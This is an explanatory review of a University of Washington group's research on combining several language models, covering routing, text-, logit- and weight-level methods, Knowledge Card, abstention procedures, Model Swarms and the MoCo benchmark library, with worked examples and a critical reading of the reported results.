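# Yulia Tsvetkov's Group on Multi-LLM Collaboration

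## The argument that one language model is not enough

Model collaboration is any method in which two or more language models jointly produce an answer or a new model. The usual alternative is a single general-purpose model that one organisation builds for every user and task. Yulia Tsvetkov, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, leads a group that researches model collaboration. Much of the work comes from Shangbin Feng, a PhD student she advises.

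The group made its general case for collaboration among large language models (multi-LLM collaboration) in a position paper, first as a preprint in February 2025 and then in revised form at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that one model underrepresents the data, skills and people of the real world, that further work on that model does not easily fix the gaps, and that several models together can cover them. At the end of 2026, the claim about gaps holds up well, at least for skills. The claim that collaboration covers them depends on how models differ from one another, a point the paper supports much less well.

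### Some basics

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The computation depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability of coming next is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over the whole vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

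Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen body of text to specialise it, for example in medicine or one community's dialect. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters (about 16.8 million numbers), a LoRA adapter of rank 8 is the product of two tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers. Retrieval changes no parameters. A search system finds relevant documents and places them in the model's input next to the question.

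### The premises and the evidence for them

The first limitation of a single language model is its training data. Developers collect the text up to some date, so it misses anything that happens later. It also excludes, or should exclude, private and copyrighted documents. Widely used languages dominate the text that is included, and people rarely write down the social norms they live by.

For skills, Feng and colleagues found a different model at the top of each of three public leaderboards on 24 November 2024. Google's Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT-4o on HELM, and a fine-tuned version of InternLM on the reasoning tasks of Big-Bench Hard. The researchers add that all of these models would do poorly beside multilingual ones on GlobalBench and DialectBench, which cover languages and dialects that the popular leaderboards leave out, but they give no scores to support this.

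On how models represent people, they cite earlier studies which found that models lean towards a Western cultural outlook and the majority opinions in their training data. Developers already train on text from all over the web, so adding more of the same kind seems unlikely to fix this. Relying on one model also gives power to the team that built it, and the teams behind the leading models draw on a narrow range of people.

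Each way of patching a single model has drawbacks. Retraining a very large model is expensive and would still leave out private text. Retrieval supplies missing facts, but a model may not make full use of the documents in its input. Fine-tuning for one skill can damage others, and in the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, the model loses abilities it had before. To represent more people's values, companies could survey neglected communities and invite their contributions, but Feng and colleagues argue that companies have little to gain commercially from doing so. Unlike the other obstacles, this one is a judgement about present incentives, which a law or a large customer could change without any advance in the technology.

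The argument for collaboration is that models with different training have different gaps, so one can fill another's gaps or catch its mistakes. A model that reviews its own answer tends to confirm it, while a model with different knowledge has a better chance of spotting an error. The position paper cites work in which models cross-examine each other, debate over several rounds, or jointly decide to decline a question because they probably lack the knowledge to answer it. Collaboration could also help with privacy. A hospital could train a small model on its own records, keep it on its own machines, and let it work with a large outside model. Much of the evidence comes from the group's own systems, including Knowledge Card for data, Model Swarms for skills, and Modular Pluralism and Scaling Participation for people.

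### Four levels of collaboration

The position paper sorts the methods by what the models exchange. At the API level (the interface through which a program queries a model), they exchange almost nothing, and the system only chooses which model in the pool answers. A router might send "What is 12 times 9?" to a small, cheap model and a question about drug interactions to a medical one. In a cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger one takes over if the answer looks doubtful.

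In text-level collaboration, models read and respond to each other's output. For example, one model drafts a short biography, another points out that an election date cannot be right, and the first revises the draft.

Logit-level collaboration combines the models' predictions for each token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". One model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The averages are 0.35 and 0.55, so the pair continues with "Canberra", although the first model alone would have favoured "Sydney". Combining predictions this way is simple only if the models share a vocabulary. The method can also involve subtracting a model's scores. For example, researchers have tuned a model to be toxic and then steered another model away from tokens the toxic one scored highly.

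At the weight level, the system combines the models' parameters. For example, one copy of a model might be fine-tuned for French and another for law. Plain averaging sets each parameter in the merged model to the mean of its values in the two copies, so 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. The hope is that the merged model retains both skills. This kind of merging requires the copies to have the same architecture.

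Feng and colleagues rank the levels of collaboration by how much computation they need to produce answers once the system is built. Text-level collaboration generally needs the most, followed by logit-level, API-level and weight-level. In a text-level debate, several models write whole answers, and each has to wait for the others. Logit-level methods also run several models but produce only one text. API-level routing usually runs only the router and one model, while a model merged at the weight level needs no more computation than any other model of its size. The ranking excludes the work done beforehand, which is often greatest for weight-level methods.

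Each part of this case had forerunners. Yilun Du and Leslie Pack Kaelbling argued in 2024 for building generative systems out of several models, mostly with examples from vision, reinforcement learning and robotics. Colin Raffel had already proposed that communities train and update models the way programmers maintain open-source software. Prateek Yadav and colleagues surveyed ways to merge specialised models and route between them in 2024, chiefly at the weight level. The position paper differs from this work in focusing only on language models, covering a wider range of methods, and claiming that collaboration addresses a problem of representation.

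### Does any model lead on everything now?

Newer models have long since overtaken those on the 2024 leaderboards, but different models still lead on different skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke down the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra led on business workflows but was worse at presentation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still led on that skill. Losing ground on one skill while gaining on others is roughly what the argument about patching would lead us to expect.

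None of the November releases was best at everything either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports results on 206 difficult professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but Astra was weak at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best in biology, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more of those tasks.

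Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored each output by the share of requirements it met, where an employee would have to meet them all. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested their successors and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's capabilities index.

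No model leads on everything, but the leaders come from very few companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of Epoch's index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Someone who wanted the best model for each job could mostly get it with two or three subscriptions. That is a sort of API-level collaboration, but it is far from the participatory development the position paper proposes. These tests measure professional work and don't cover dialects or values.

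### From "no best model" to "a better combination"

Even if no model is best at everything, it does not follow that a combination of models beats the best single model on any one task. A router that always picks the best model for mathematics and the best model for code only matches those models on those tasks. It outperforms any single model only on the average across tasks.

A multi-model system can outperform its best single model on a task if the models fail on different questions and the system can select the right model for each one. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70. If the stronger model also answers those 70 correctly, perfect routing still yields 80. If 10 of the 70 are questions that the stronger model gets wrong, perfect routing yields 90. A system can also improve through collaborative emergence, in which the combined models solve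 problems that each of them failed alone.

In the group's later experiments, collaboration did not always help. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced *MoCo*, a software library of 26 collaboration methods, and found that collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of the settings they tried. In one pool of three small general-purpose models, the best single model averaged 0.582 across six areas. One way of training a router raised the average to 0.644, but another lowered it to 0.539.

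Adding models can also undo a gain. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) opens with a mathematics problem that Qwen got wrong alone but right when it chose tokens together with Llama. When a third model, GLM, was added, the answer was wrong again. This is a single example, but it shows that a larger pool is not always better.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which Tsvetkov co-authored, gives reason to doubt that the gaps differ much between models. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and used software to score how close in meaning the answers were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases.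 The researchers warn that a group of models may lack real diversity if its members had similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are far too easy a comparison. The software rates two answers to the same request as similar even when their ideas differ, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Their criticism shrinks the effect without removing it, because the original same-request pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often. Both studies concern open-ended writing. For facts or mathematics, the relevant question is whether models make the same mistakes, and similarity of style is at best a rough guide to that.

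### One model with several prompts

The position paper's text level includes systems in which each agent (a model instance with a role of its own) is "seeded by different models/prompts". Under this definition, the agents can all be the same model with different prompts. If one model is run three times, as a writer, a critic and a fact-checker, the three agents exchange text and may well improve the answer, but they share every parameter and every gap in their training data. For example, if the training data lacks the past year's medical literature, the fact-checker can't draw on it either.

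Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting alone reliably raised the measured diversity of answers. But a prompted model can still draw only on what it learned in training, and the argument from underrepresentation is about what training left out. In the MoCo paper, Feng and colleagues use a stricter description, of models "trained by different people, on different data", and they tested whether the difference matters. They kept the pool at eight models and varied how many were distinct: one model eight times, two models four times each, four models twice each, or eight different models. Results improved steadily with the number of distinct models. Since the size of the pool stayed the same, extra computation alone does not explain the gain. The argument depends on models that meet the stricter description, so gains from prompt-only agents should not count as evidence for it.

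### Two alternatives, and what the authors concede

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues respond to two opposing positions. The first is that developers should keep augmenting a single model, with LoRA adapters for missing skills and retrieval for missing facts. They reply that adapters risk harming the model's existing skills, that the model is not guaranteed to use retrieved text well, and that neither technique lets outsiders take part in development. The second is that a future single model might close all the gaps. They concede that this is possible, but argue that collaboration is a more concrete path today and is more efficient because it reuses existing models.

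The reply about retrieval also counts against text-level collaboration, since a model may fail to use outside text whether a search engine or another model supplied it. The reply about adapters conflicts with the paper's classification, which counts combining several LoRA adapters as weight-level collaboration. One model with many adapters from different communities therefore looks like both an alternative to the proposal and an instance of it.

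The other rival position is to collaborate inside one model. Communities could pool their data, engineering teams could train separate parts, and users could contribute their preferences to a joint round of training. Feng and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it less natural. Open-source developers already share finished models. Feng and colleagues counted 2,134,229 on the Hugging Face website in October 2025, up from the 1,261,059 that Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint for that January. The companies that could afford a joint model have competitive reasons to keep their development closed.

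The count shows that people share many models, though a lightly fine-tuned copy of a popular model counts the same as one trained from scratch. The point about companies is fair, but a company that keeps its parameters secret also limits collaboration. Its models can't be merged with others, so they can join mainly at the API and text levels, and the text level is the most expensive of the four.

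The authors acknowledge that the approach has seen "limited uptake in large-scale and industry settings beyond academic papers". They suspect that one cause is the need to train extra parts, such as routers, when developers usually share only a model's weights, and they want future methods to work with the weights alone. They also note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate collaboration. Wider participation is difficult too, they acknowledge, because the people whom current models serve worst are often the least able to train and contribute a model. They suggest an automated system that would take a few sentences of complaint from a user, gather data and train the missing model on the user's behalf.

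## Filling and detecting gaps in a model's knowledge

In their position paper, Feng and colleagues argue that one model is often not enough to produce a reliable answer. They claim both that other models can fill gaps in a model's knowledge and that other models can detect those gaps, so that the model can abstain (decline to answer). A system could do well at one task and badly at the other, and the group built separate systems for the two, both at the text level.

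### Knowledge from small specialised models

*Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) paired one large model with 25 small ones. Each small model, or "knowledge card", was a copy of OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained further on text from one domain or source, such as biomedical papers, legal contracts, Wikipedia or Yelp reviews. The large model was OpenAI's Codex, which had 175 billion parameters and training data that ended around 2021. The results show that the method could work, but not how much it would add to a model of 2026, since OpenAI replaced Codex long ago.

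A card does not look anything up. It takes in the question and writes a continuation, which serves as a background passage. Small models often drift off the subject or make things up, so the passages go through three filters:

- **Relevance.** A separate model turns the question and each passage into vectors, and the system keeps the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
- **Length.** A summarising model shortens what is left, so that passages from several cards fit into the large model's input.
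- **Factuality.** Each passage gets a score *s* between 0 and 1. This is the average of two ratings: how faithful the summary is to the original passage, and how well the most supportive text from a Wikipedia search backs it up.

The system keeps the few passages with the highest factuality scores and draws from them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*s*), where *s* is the score. A passage that scores 0.9 is about 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.5. The random draw gives lower-scoring passages a chance because reference works may not yet cover a new fact.

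The system can pass the result to Codex in two ways. In the "bottom-up" version, every card generates three passages, 75 in all. The filters cut these to five and then three, which the system places before the question. In the "top-down" version, the system first asks Codex whether it needs more information. If Codex answers yes, the system either chooses a card that matches Codex's description of the information it needs (automatic selection) or has Codex pick a card from a list (explicit selection). Codex then receives that card's most factual passage.

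One of the paper's examples is the question "Who is the senior senator from Tom Brady's birth place?" In the top-down version with automatic selection, Codex generated a request for the state Brady is from, and a card produced a passage about his hometown of San Mateo, California. Codex then indicated that no more information was needed. The card had supplied only the place, so the senator's name had to come from Codex's own parameters. In the bottom-up version, the input also included a passage from another card that named Dianne Feinstein as California's senior senator. This input was more complete, but the bottom-up version adds passages whether or not Codex needs them.

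The researchers ran six tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Two tests involve classifying news articles, one as true or false and the other as trusted, hoax, propaganda or satire. The other three involve identifying who won particular races in the 2022 US midterm elections, which took place after Codex's training data ended. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Codex alone | Best rival system | Bottom-up | Top-down, automatic | Top-down, explicit |
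|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.3 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Misinformation, two classes | 65.6 | 78.8 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 91.3 |
| Misinformation, four classes | 52.8 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 63.0 | 69.4 |
| Midterms, no options given | 55.1 | 55.6 | 83.6 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| Midterms, two options | 90.9 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Midterms, four options | 60.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 63.0 | 67.6 |

A version of Knowledge Card came first on every test, but which version varied. On the two-option election test, two of the three versions did worse than Codex alone. The paper's headline gain of 6.6% on MMLU is relative, and amounts to 4.5 percentage points.

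The election results are the best evidence that a small model can fill a gap in another model's knowledge. The researchers trained one card on news about the midterms. In 88 of the 510 races, the incumbent was not re-elected. Codex alone named the winner in one of these, and with the cards it named 42, 63 or 77, depending on the version. A rival system that gave Codex passages retrieved from the same news scored 52.1% when the questions listed no answer options, lower than Codex with no help. So the card helped Codex more than searching the same news did, at least with the search methods of the time.

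The factuality filter mattered most when the researchers removed each filter in turn. But they concede that it favours well-documented subjects and existing knowledge, so it works against the new and obscure facts that the cards are meant to supply. More cards did not always help. With ChatGPT as the large model, accuracy on the two-class misinformation test (averaged over the classes) rose from 80.1% with no cards to 85.7% with four. It fell to 76.5% when the researchers added a fifth card, trained on Wikipedia, although macro F1, a second measure, rose.

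The top-down version also depends on the large model correctly identifying when it needs more information. Codex sometimes answered "no" when asked whether it needed more, then got the question wrong. When the researchers worded this yes-or-no question in three different ways, the answers were inconsistent in 20.1% of cases.

### When a model should decline to answer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. The easiest check is to ask the model whether its answer is right, but models tend to confirm their own answers because the check relies on the same parameters. The researchers measured abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which a method correctly decided whether the model should answer. Methods that only prompt the model, including Knowledge Card's question about whether the model needs more information, averaged 47.5%. Methods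 that set a cut-off on the model's confidence did better, at 59.5%, but choosing the cut-off requires questions with known answers, and the chosen cut-off may not suit other subjects.

The group proposed two procedures that need no such set. In the cooperative one, a model answers, several reviewers comment, and a judge model uses the comments to decide whether to accept the answer. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model prompted to write a background passage from the standpoint of a different field before each review.

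The competitive procedure tests whether a model changes its answer when other models present alternatives. Suppose a model answers that Saturn is the planet with the most moons. Other models write passages in support of Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune, and the first model answers the question again after each passage. If it changes its answer in most cases, the system abstains. The idea is that a model will keep its answer if it has solid knowledge and change it if it was guessing.

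The researchers tested both procedures against 11 existing methods, using three models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT) on four sets of questions. In 9 of the 12 combinations, one of the new procedures had the highest reliable accuracy, which is the share of given answers that are correct. A system can raise its reliable accuracy by hardly ever answering. For example, if a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and the system lets through only ten answers, all correct, the system's reliable accuracy is 100%. But it has made the right decision on only 50 questions, by giving 10 correct answers and withholding 40 wrong ones, and it has also withheld 50 correct answers.

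With ChatGPT on MMLU, the competitive procedure reached a reliable accuracy of 94.7%, but its abstention accuracy was only 60.2%. Together with the paper's other measures, these figures imply that it answered about 34 of every 100 questions and withheld about 38 correct answers. A simpler method asked ChatGPT the same question several times and abstained if the answers varied too much. Its abstention accuracy was 74.3%, better than any of the collaborative methods. Across all the combinations, collaboration improved abstention accuracy by at most 19.3% over the strongest existing method. The competitive procedure is a reasonable choice where a wrong answer is much worse than none, but a poor one for most other purposes.

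It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from using different models. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's abstention accuracy was 71.2% with other models as reviewers and 56.4% when it reviewed itself under several prompts. ChatGPT did better reviewing itself (72.6%) than with other models as reviewers (66.0%). Reviewers probably help more when they are stronger than the model they review. ChatGPT's better result does not count as collaboration under the stricter definition, which requires models with different training.

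The researchers also asked about elections held in 2023, on which the models should always have abstained because their training data was too old. The competitive procedure abstained most often. Across the methods, though, the models tended to abstain less often on elections in Africa and Asia, so the safeguard was weaker for regions that models already tend to serve badly.

### A less favourable comparison

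Knowledge Card and multi-agent feedback both did poorly when the group compared collaboration methods in its MoCo library. Feng and colleagues used two pools of three models each, one specialised and one general-purpose. Knowledge Card averaged 0.471 and 0.534 on the two pools, compared with 0.549 and 0.582 for the best single model. The multi-agent feedback method, which MoCo adapts from the abstention paper, averaged 0.415 and 0.475. Knowledge Card beat the best single model on reasoning in both pools, but trailed it on question answering, where extra knowledge ought to help most, by 0.494 to 0.588 in the first pool and 0.492 to 0.504 in the second.

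The researchers caution that MoCo "does not aim to be a reproducibility study", and its adaptations omit much of the original methods. In MoCo's description of Knowledge Card, every model in the pool writes a paragraph of background and one model answers using all of them. This version has no filters, no step in which the model can decline help, and no cards trained on particular subjects. Even the specialised pool consists of three models fine-tuned on different collections of instructions and conversations, rather than on a subject such as election news. MoCo's version of the feedback method keeps the reviewing but drops the decision to abstain. The models revise their answers after reading the comments, and MoCo scores the final answer, so the low score is not evidence about how well the method detects gaps.

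In the Knowledge Card evaluation, unfiltered background from models with largely the same knowledge made answers worse on average. This fits the original finding that the factuality filter mattered most, and suggests that the early gains came more from well-chosen training data and careful filtering than from having several models.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models can correct each other only if they fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models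 from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would cause many models to be marked wrong for the same answer.

Majority voting helps less when models make the same errors. Suppose three models each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong on a question is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. The majority is therefore wrong on 10.4 questions on average and right on 89.6. Now suppose that ten of each model's 20 errors fall on the same ten questions, while the rest fall independently among the other 90. The majority gets the ten shared questions wrong and about three more, which leaves 86.9 right on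 average. If all 20 errors coincide, the majority gets 80 right, the same as one model alone, despite the cost of running two more.

When questions have four options, wrong models can disagree with each other. In the independent case, exactly two models are wrong on 9.6 questions. If they choose among the wrong options at random, they agree and form a wrong majority on 3.2 of these, but at Helm's agreement rate of 60% they do so on 5.8. On the rest, all three models disagree, which a system can treat as a sign to abstain, but it gets no such sign when the wrong models agree.

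Real votes can do worse than these examples because models differ in accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. A simple vote would count the weakest model as much as the strongest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested every trio from another set of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the vote scored on average ten percentage points below the trio's best member, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

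Multiple-choice tests may also hide how often models fail together. In a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong when the answer options were shown, but ten that every model got wrong when the options were removed. In a separate test, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. No method that selects one of the models' answers, whether by voting or routing, can get those problems right. Knowledge Card can in principle avoid this limit, because its large model is given new information and writes a new answer.

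Choosing the pool carefully helps a little. When Chen matched models for accuracy, a trio of different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different 38 models were by how poorly their responses compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because current models differ so little. The midterm card was different because its training data contained election results that Codex's could not. Shared errors are therefore less of a concern when a model trained for the purpose fills a known gap than when one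 general-purpose model checks another.

When one model checks another, a false claim goes undetected if both accept it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the rate at which this happens as *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent, 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% when it is 0.36.

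Those two correlations come from the study's own measurements, which used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim hardly differed, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of the individual models made more difference, so someone choosing a model to check another's answers should prioritize accuracy over picking one from a different company.

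## Combining the skills of several models

One sentence of background text can supply a missing fact, but not a skill such as multi-step arithmetic. The group's main method for combining skills builds a new model from the weights of existing ones. *Model Swarms* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts particle swarm optimisation, a search method from 1995 in which many candidate solutions move at once and steer towards the best ones found so far.

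### How Model Swarms searches

A model's parameters can serve as coordinates, so a model with a billion parameters is a point in a space with a billion dimensions. Two fine-tuned copies of a model are two points, and every point on the line between them is also a model, though not necessarily a good one. Model Swarms moves a group of models through this space and looks for the point that scores highest on a utility function *f*, which takes a model and returns one number, such as its accuracy on 200 validation questions. The search uses only this number, so *f* could also be a rating from another model.

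The researchers started with ten models and added ten more, each at a random point between two of the originals. Each model also has a velocity, which at first points towards another model chosen at random. In every round, the algorithm updates each model's velocity *v* and then its position *x*:

*v* ← (1/*C*) × [ *r<sub>v</sub>φ<sub>v</sub>v + r<sub>p</sub>φ<sub>p</sub>(p − x) + r<sub>g</sub>φ<sub>g</sub>(g − x) − r<sub>w</sub>φ<sub>w</sub>(w − x)* ]

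*x* ← *x* + *λv*

- *p* is the model's personal best, the highest-scoring point on its own path so far.
- *g* and *w* are the global best and global worst, the highest- and lowest-scoring points that any model in the swarm has reached.
- *φ<sub>v</sub>*, *φ<sub>p</sub>*, *φ<sub>g</sub>* and *φ<sub>w</sub>* are coefficients between 0 and 1. They set the strength of the model's inertia, its pull towards *p*, its pull towards *g* and its push away from *w*.
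- *r<sub>v</sub>*, *r<sub>p</sub>*, *r<sub>g</sub>* and *r<sub>w</sub>* are random numbers between 0 and 1, new for every update.
- *C* is the sum of the four products *rφ*, which keeps the velocity from growing just because the coefficients are large.
- *λ* is the step length.

A model with only two parameters might start at *x* = (1, 1), with *v* = (1, 0), *p* = (2, 1), *g* = (3, 2) and *w* = (0, 1). In this example, every random number is 1, the coefficients are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the step length is 0.5. The coefficients add up to 1, so *C* = 1. Inertia contributes 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 0), the personal best 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0), the global best 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), and the global worst −0.1 × (−1, 0) = (0.1, 0). The new velocity is their sum, (1.4, 0.4). Adding half of it to *x* moves the model to (1.7, 1.2).

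After each move, the algorithm scores the models again and updates *p*, *g* and *w*. A model that goes five rounds without improving on its personal best returns to that point with zero velocity. The step length shrinks by 5% per round. The search stops after 50 rounds, or sooner if ten rounds pass without a new global best, and outputs the single model at *g*.

The formula limits what the search can find. Every pull is a difference between points already in the swarm, so each new model is a weighted sum of the ten starting models, with weights that add up to 1 (some may be negative). However many parameters the models have, the search chooses only those ten weights. It recombines what the starting models contain and has no source of new facts. This fits the researchers' finding that the method did not reliably help models memorise unseen text.

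### What the search achieved

The ten starting models were copies of Google's Gemma-7B, each with a LoRA adapter trained on a different part of a public instruction dataset. Feng and colleagues compared Model Swarms with 12 other ways of using the models or their training data, such as picking the best model, averaging the parameters or taking a vote. Model Swarms came first on all nine test datasets, with an average relative gain of 13.3% over the second-best method. The gain varied a lot between datasets. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Model Swarms scored 0.459 and the second-best method 0.354, while on MMLU the scores were 0.583 and 0.568.

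To get these scores, the researchers ran searches with many combinations of coefficients and kept the model with the highest validation score. The average MMLU score across the combinations was 0.557, below the best rival's. On NLGraph, a test of reasoning about networks, the average was 0.585, compared with 0.672 for the reported model and 0.568 for the best rival. In repeated runs, 73% of searches beat every rival. Choosing the model on validation data is fair, but someone who runs the search once should expect a smaller gain than the one reported.

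The method can also adapt models to opposing preferences. The researchers trained two reward models (models that rate answers), one favouring long, thorough answers and the other short, direct ones. Separate searches scored 0.770 on the verbose reward model and 0.639 on the concise one, compared with 0.682 and 0.599 for the best rival. Several rivals did well on only one of the two. A merging method called SLERP, for example, scored 0.611 and 0.204.

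In another test, a pool of ten distinct models did 35.3% better on average than one model repeated ten times. With ten identical models, every difference in the formula is zero, so the search returns the model it began with. The 35.3% therefore compares searching with not searching, and is weaker evidence for the benefit of diversity than it seems. Pools with two or five distinct models are more informative, and scores generally rose with the number of distinct models. The researchers also removed the strongest starting model and ran the search on the other nine. The result beat the removed model by 35.4% on average across four datasets, so the method does more than find the best model in the pool.

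Model Swarms only partly supports the claim that one model is not enough. It is better evidence for building a model out of separately trained parts than for running several models together, because its output is a single model of ordinary size. All ten starting models also share a base model and were trained by one team, so they are much more alike than models built by different people on different data. Separate training did do better in one comparison, where a model trained on all ten datasets at once scored 0.445 on MMLU and 0.143 on GSM8k, while the best separately trained model scored 0.537 and 0.237. But the search makes a new model for each task, and no single output combined all ten skills. When one model had to serve two related tasks, such as two medical exams, it beat the other methods by an average of 5.7%.

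For models with different architectures, the researchers tried a version they describe as a prototype, which searches for the best mix of the models' next-token probabilities instead of their parameters. With four Gemma and four Mistral models, the best score rose by 5.7% on one dataset and 11.9% on another.

### Which kinds of collaboration fail

The group released its MoCo library in January 2026 and has since revised it. Feng and colleagues used it to compare Model Swarms with other collaboration methods on the same two pools of three models, one pool specialised and the other general-purpose. Overall, the methods brought gains in 61.0% of settings, but results varied widely. The table gives average scores over six areas for some of the 26 methods. A dash means the method could not run because the models' architectures or vocabularies differ.

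| Method | Level | Specialised pool | General-purpose pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | none | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Model Swarms | weight | 0.729 | – |
| Sparta Alignment | text | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| Heterogeneous Swarms | text | 0.563 | 0.662 |
| LLM Blender | text | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Multi-agent refine | text | 0.473 | 0.541 |
| Logit fusion | logit | 0.450 | – |
| Logit contrastive | logit | 0.374 | – |

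Besides Model Swarms, the group developed two of these methods, Sparta Alignment and Heterogeneous Swarms. In Sparta Alignment, two models answer the same request, the others judge, and the models then train on the winning and losing answers. Models that win gain more weight as judges. Heterogeneous Swarms uses particle swarm optimisation to decide which models pass their text to which others. LLM Blender, from another team, ranks the models' answers and merges the best ones.

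Nine of the 24 methods with results on the specialised pool scored lower on average than the best single model. These included both logit-level methods, Knowledge Card, and the methods in which untrained models read each other's answers and revise their own. Revision was especially harmful on requests that a model should refuse.

The four successful methods in the table can all train or tune something on practice data, whereas the best single model gets no extra training. Some of their advantage may come from this adaptation rather than from collaboration. About half of Model Swarms' lead comes from one area, instruction following, which is scored by a reward model. Without that area, Model Swarms still clearly outperforms the best single model, with an average of 0.693 compared with 0.584.

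### Problems that no model solved alone

Collaborative emergence means that the system correctly answers questions that every model in the pool got wrong. This is a stronger claim than a higher average, which could come from passing each question to a model that can already answer it. The group has measured collaborative emergence three times, each time in a different way.

In the Model Swarms paper, the models solved an average of 44.8% of the questions that all the starting models had failed, across four datasets. A question counted as solved if at least one model in the swarm answered it correctly after the search. This rule is generous because a user gets only the final model. Chance could also produce a similar number. A random guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, and at least one of two random guesses is right 43.75% of the time.

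MoCo uses a stricter rule that counts only the system's own answer. Across a range of tasks and methods, systems built from the specialised pool solved 18.5% of the problems that all three models had failed. Separate measurements gave 15.8% for question answering, 14.1% for safety and 17.6% for coding. The question-answering figure is below the 25% expected from blind guessing on four-option questions, so on its own it doesn't show a new skill. Coding is better evidence, since a random guess almost never produces a working program. Sparta Alignment solved 38.1% of the coding problems that every model had failed, and Model Swarms solved 28.6%. But the coding test has only 114 problems, and the best model alone solved 55% of them, so these percentages are based on at most 51 problems.

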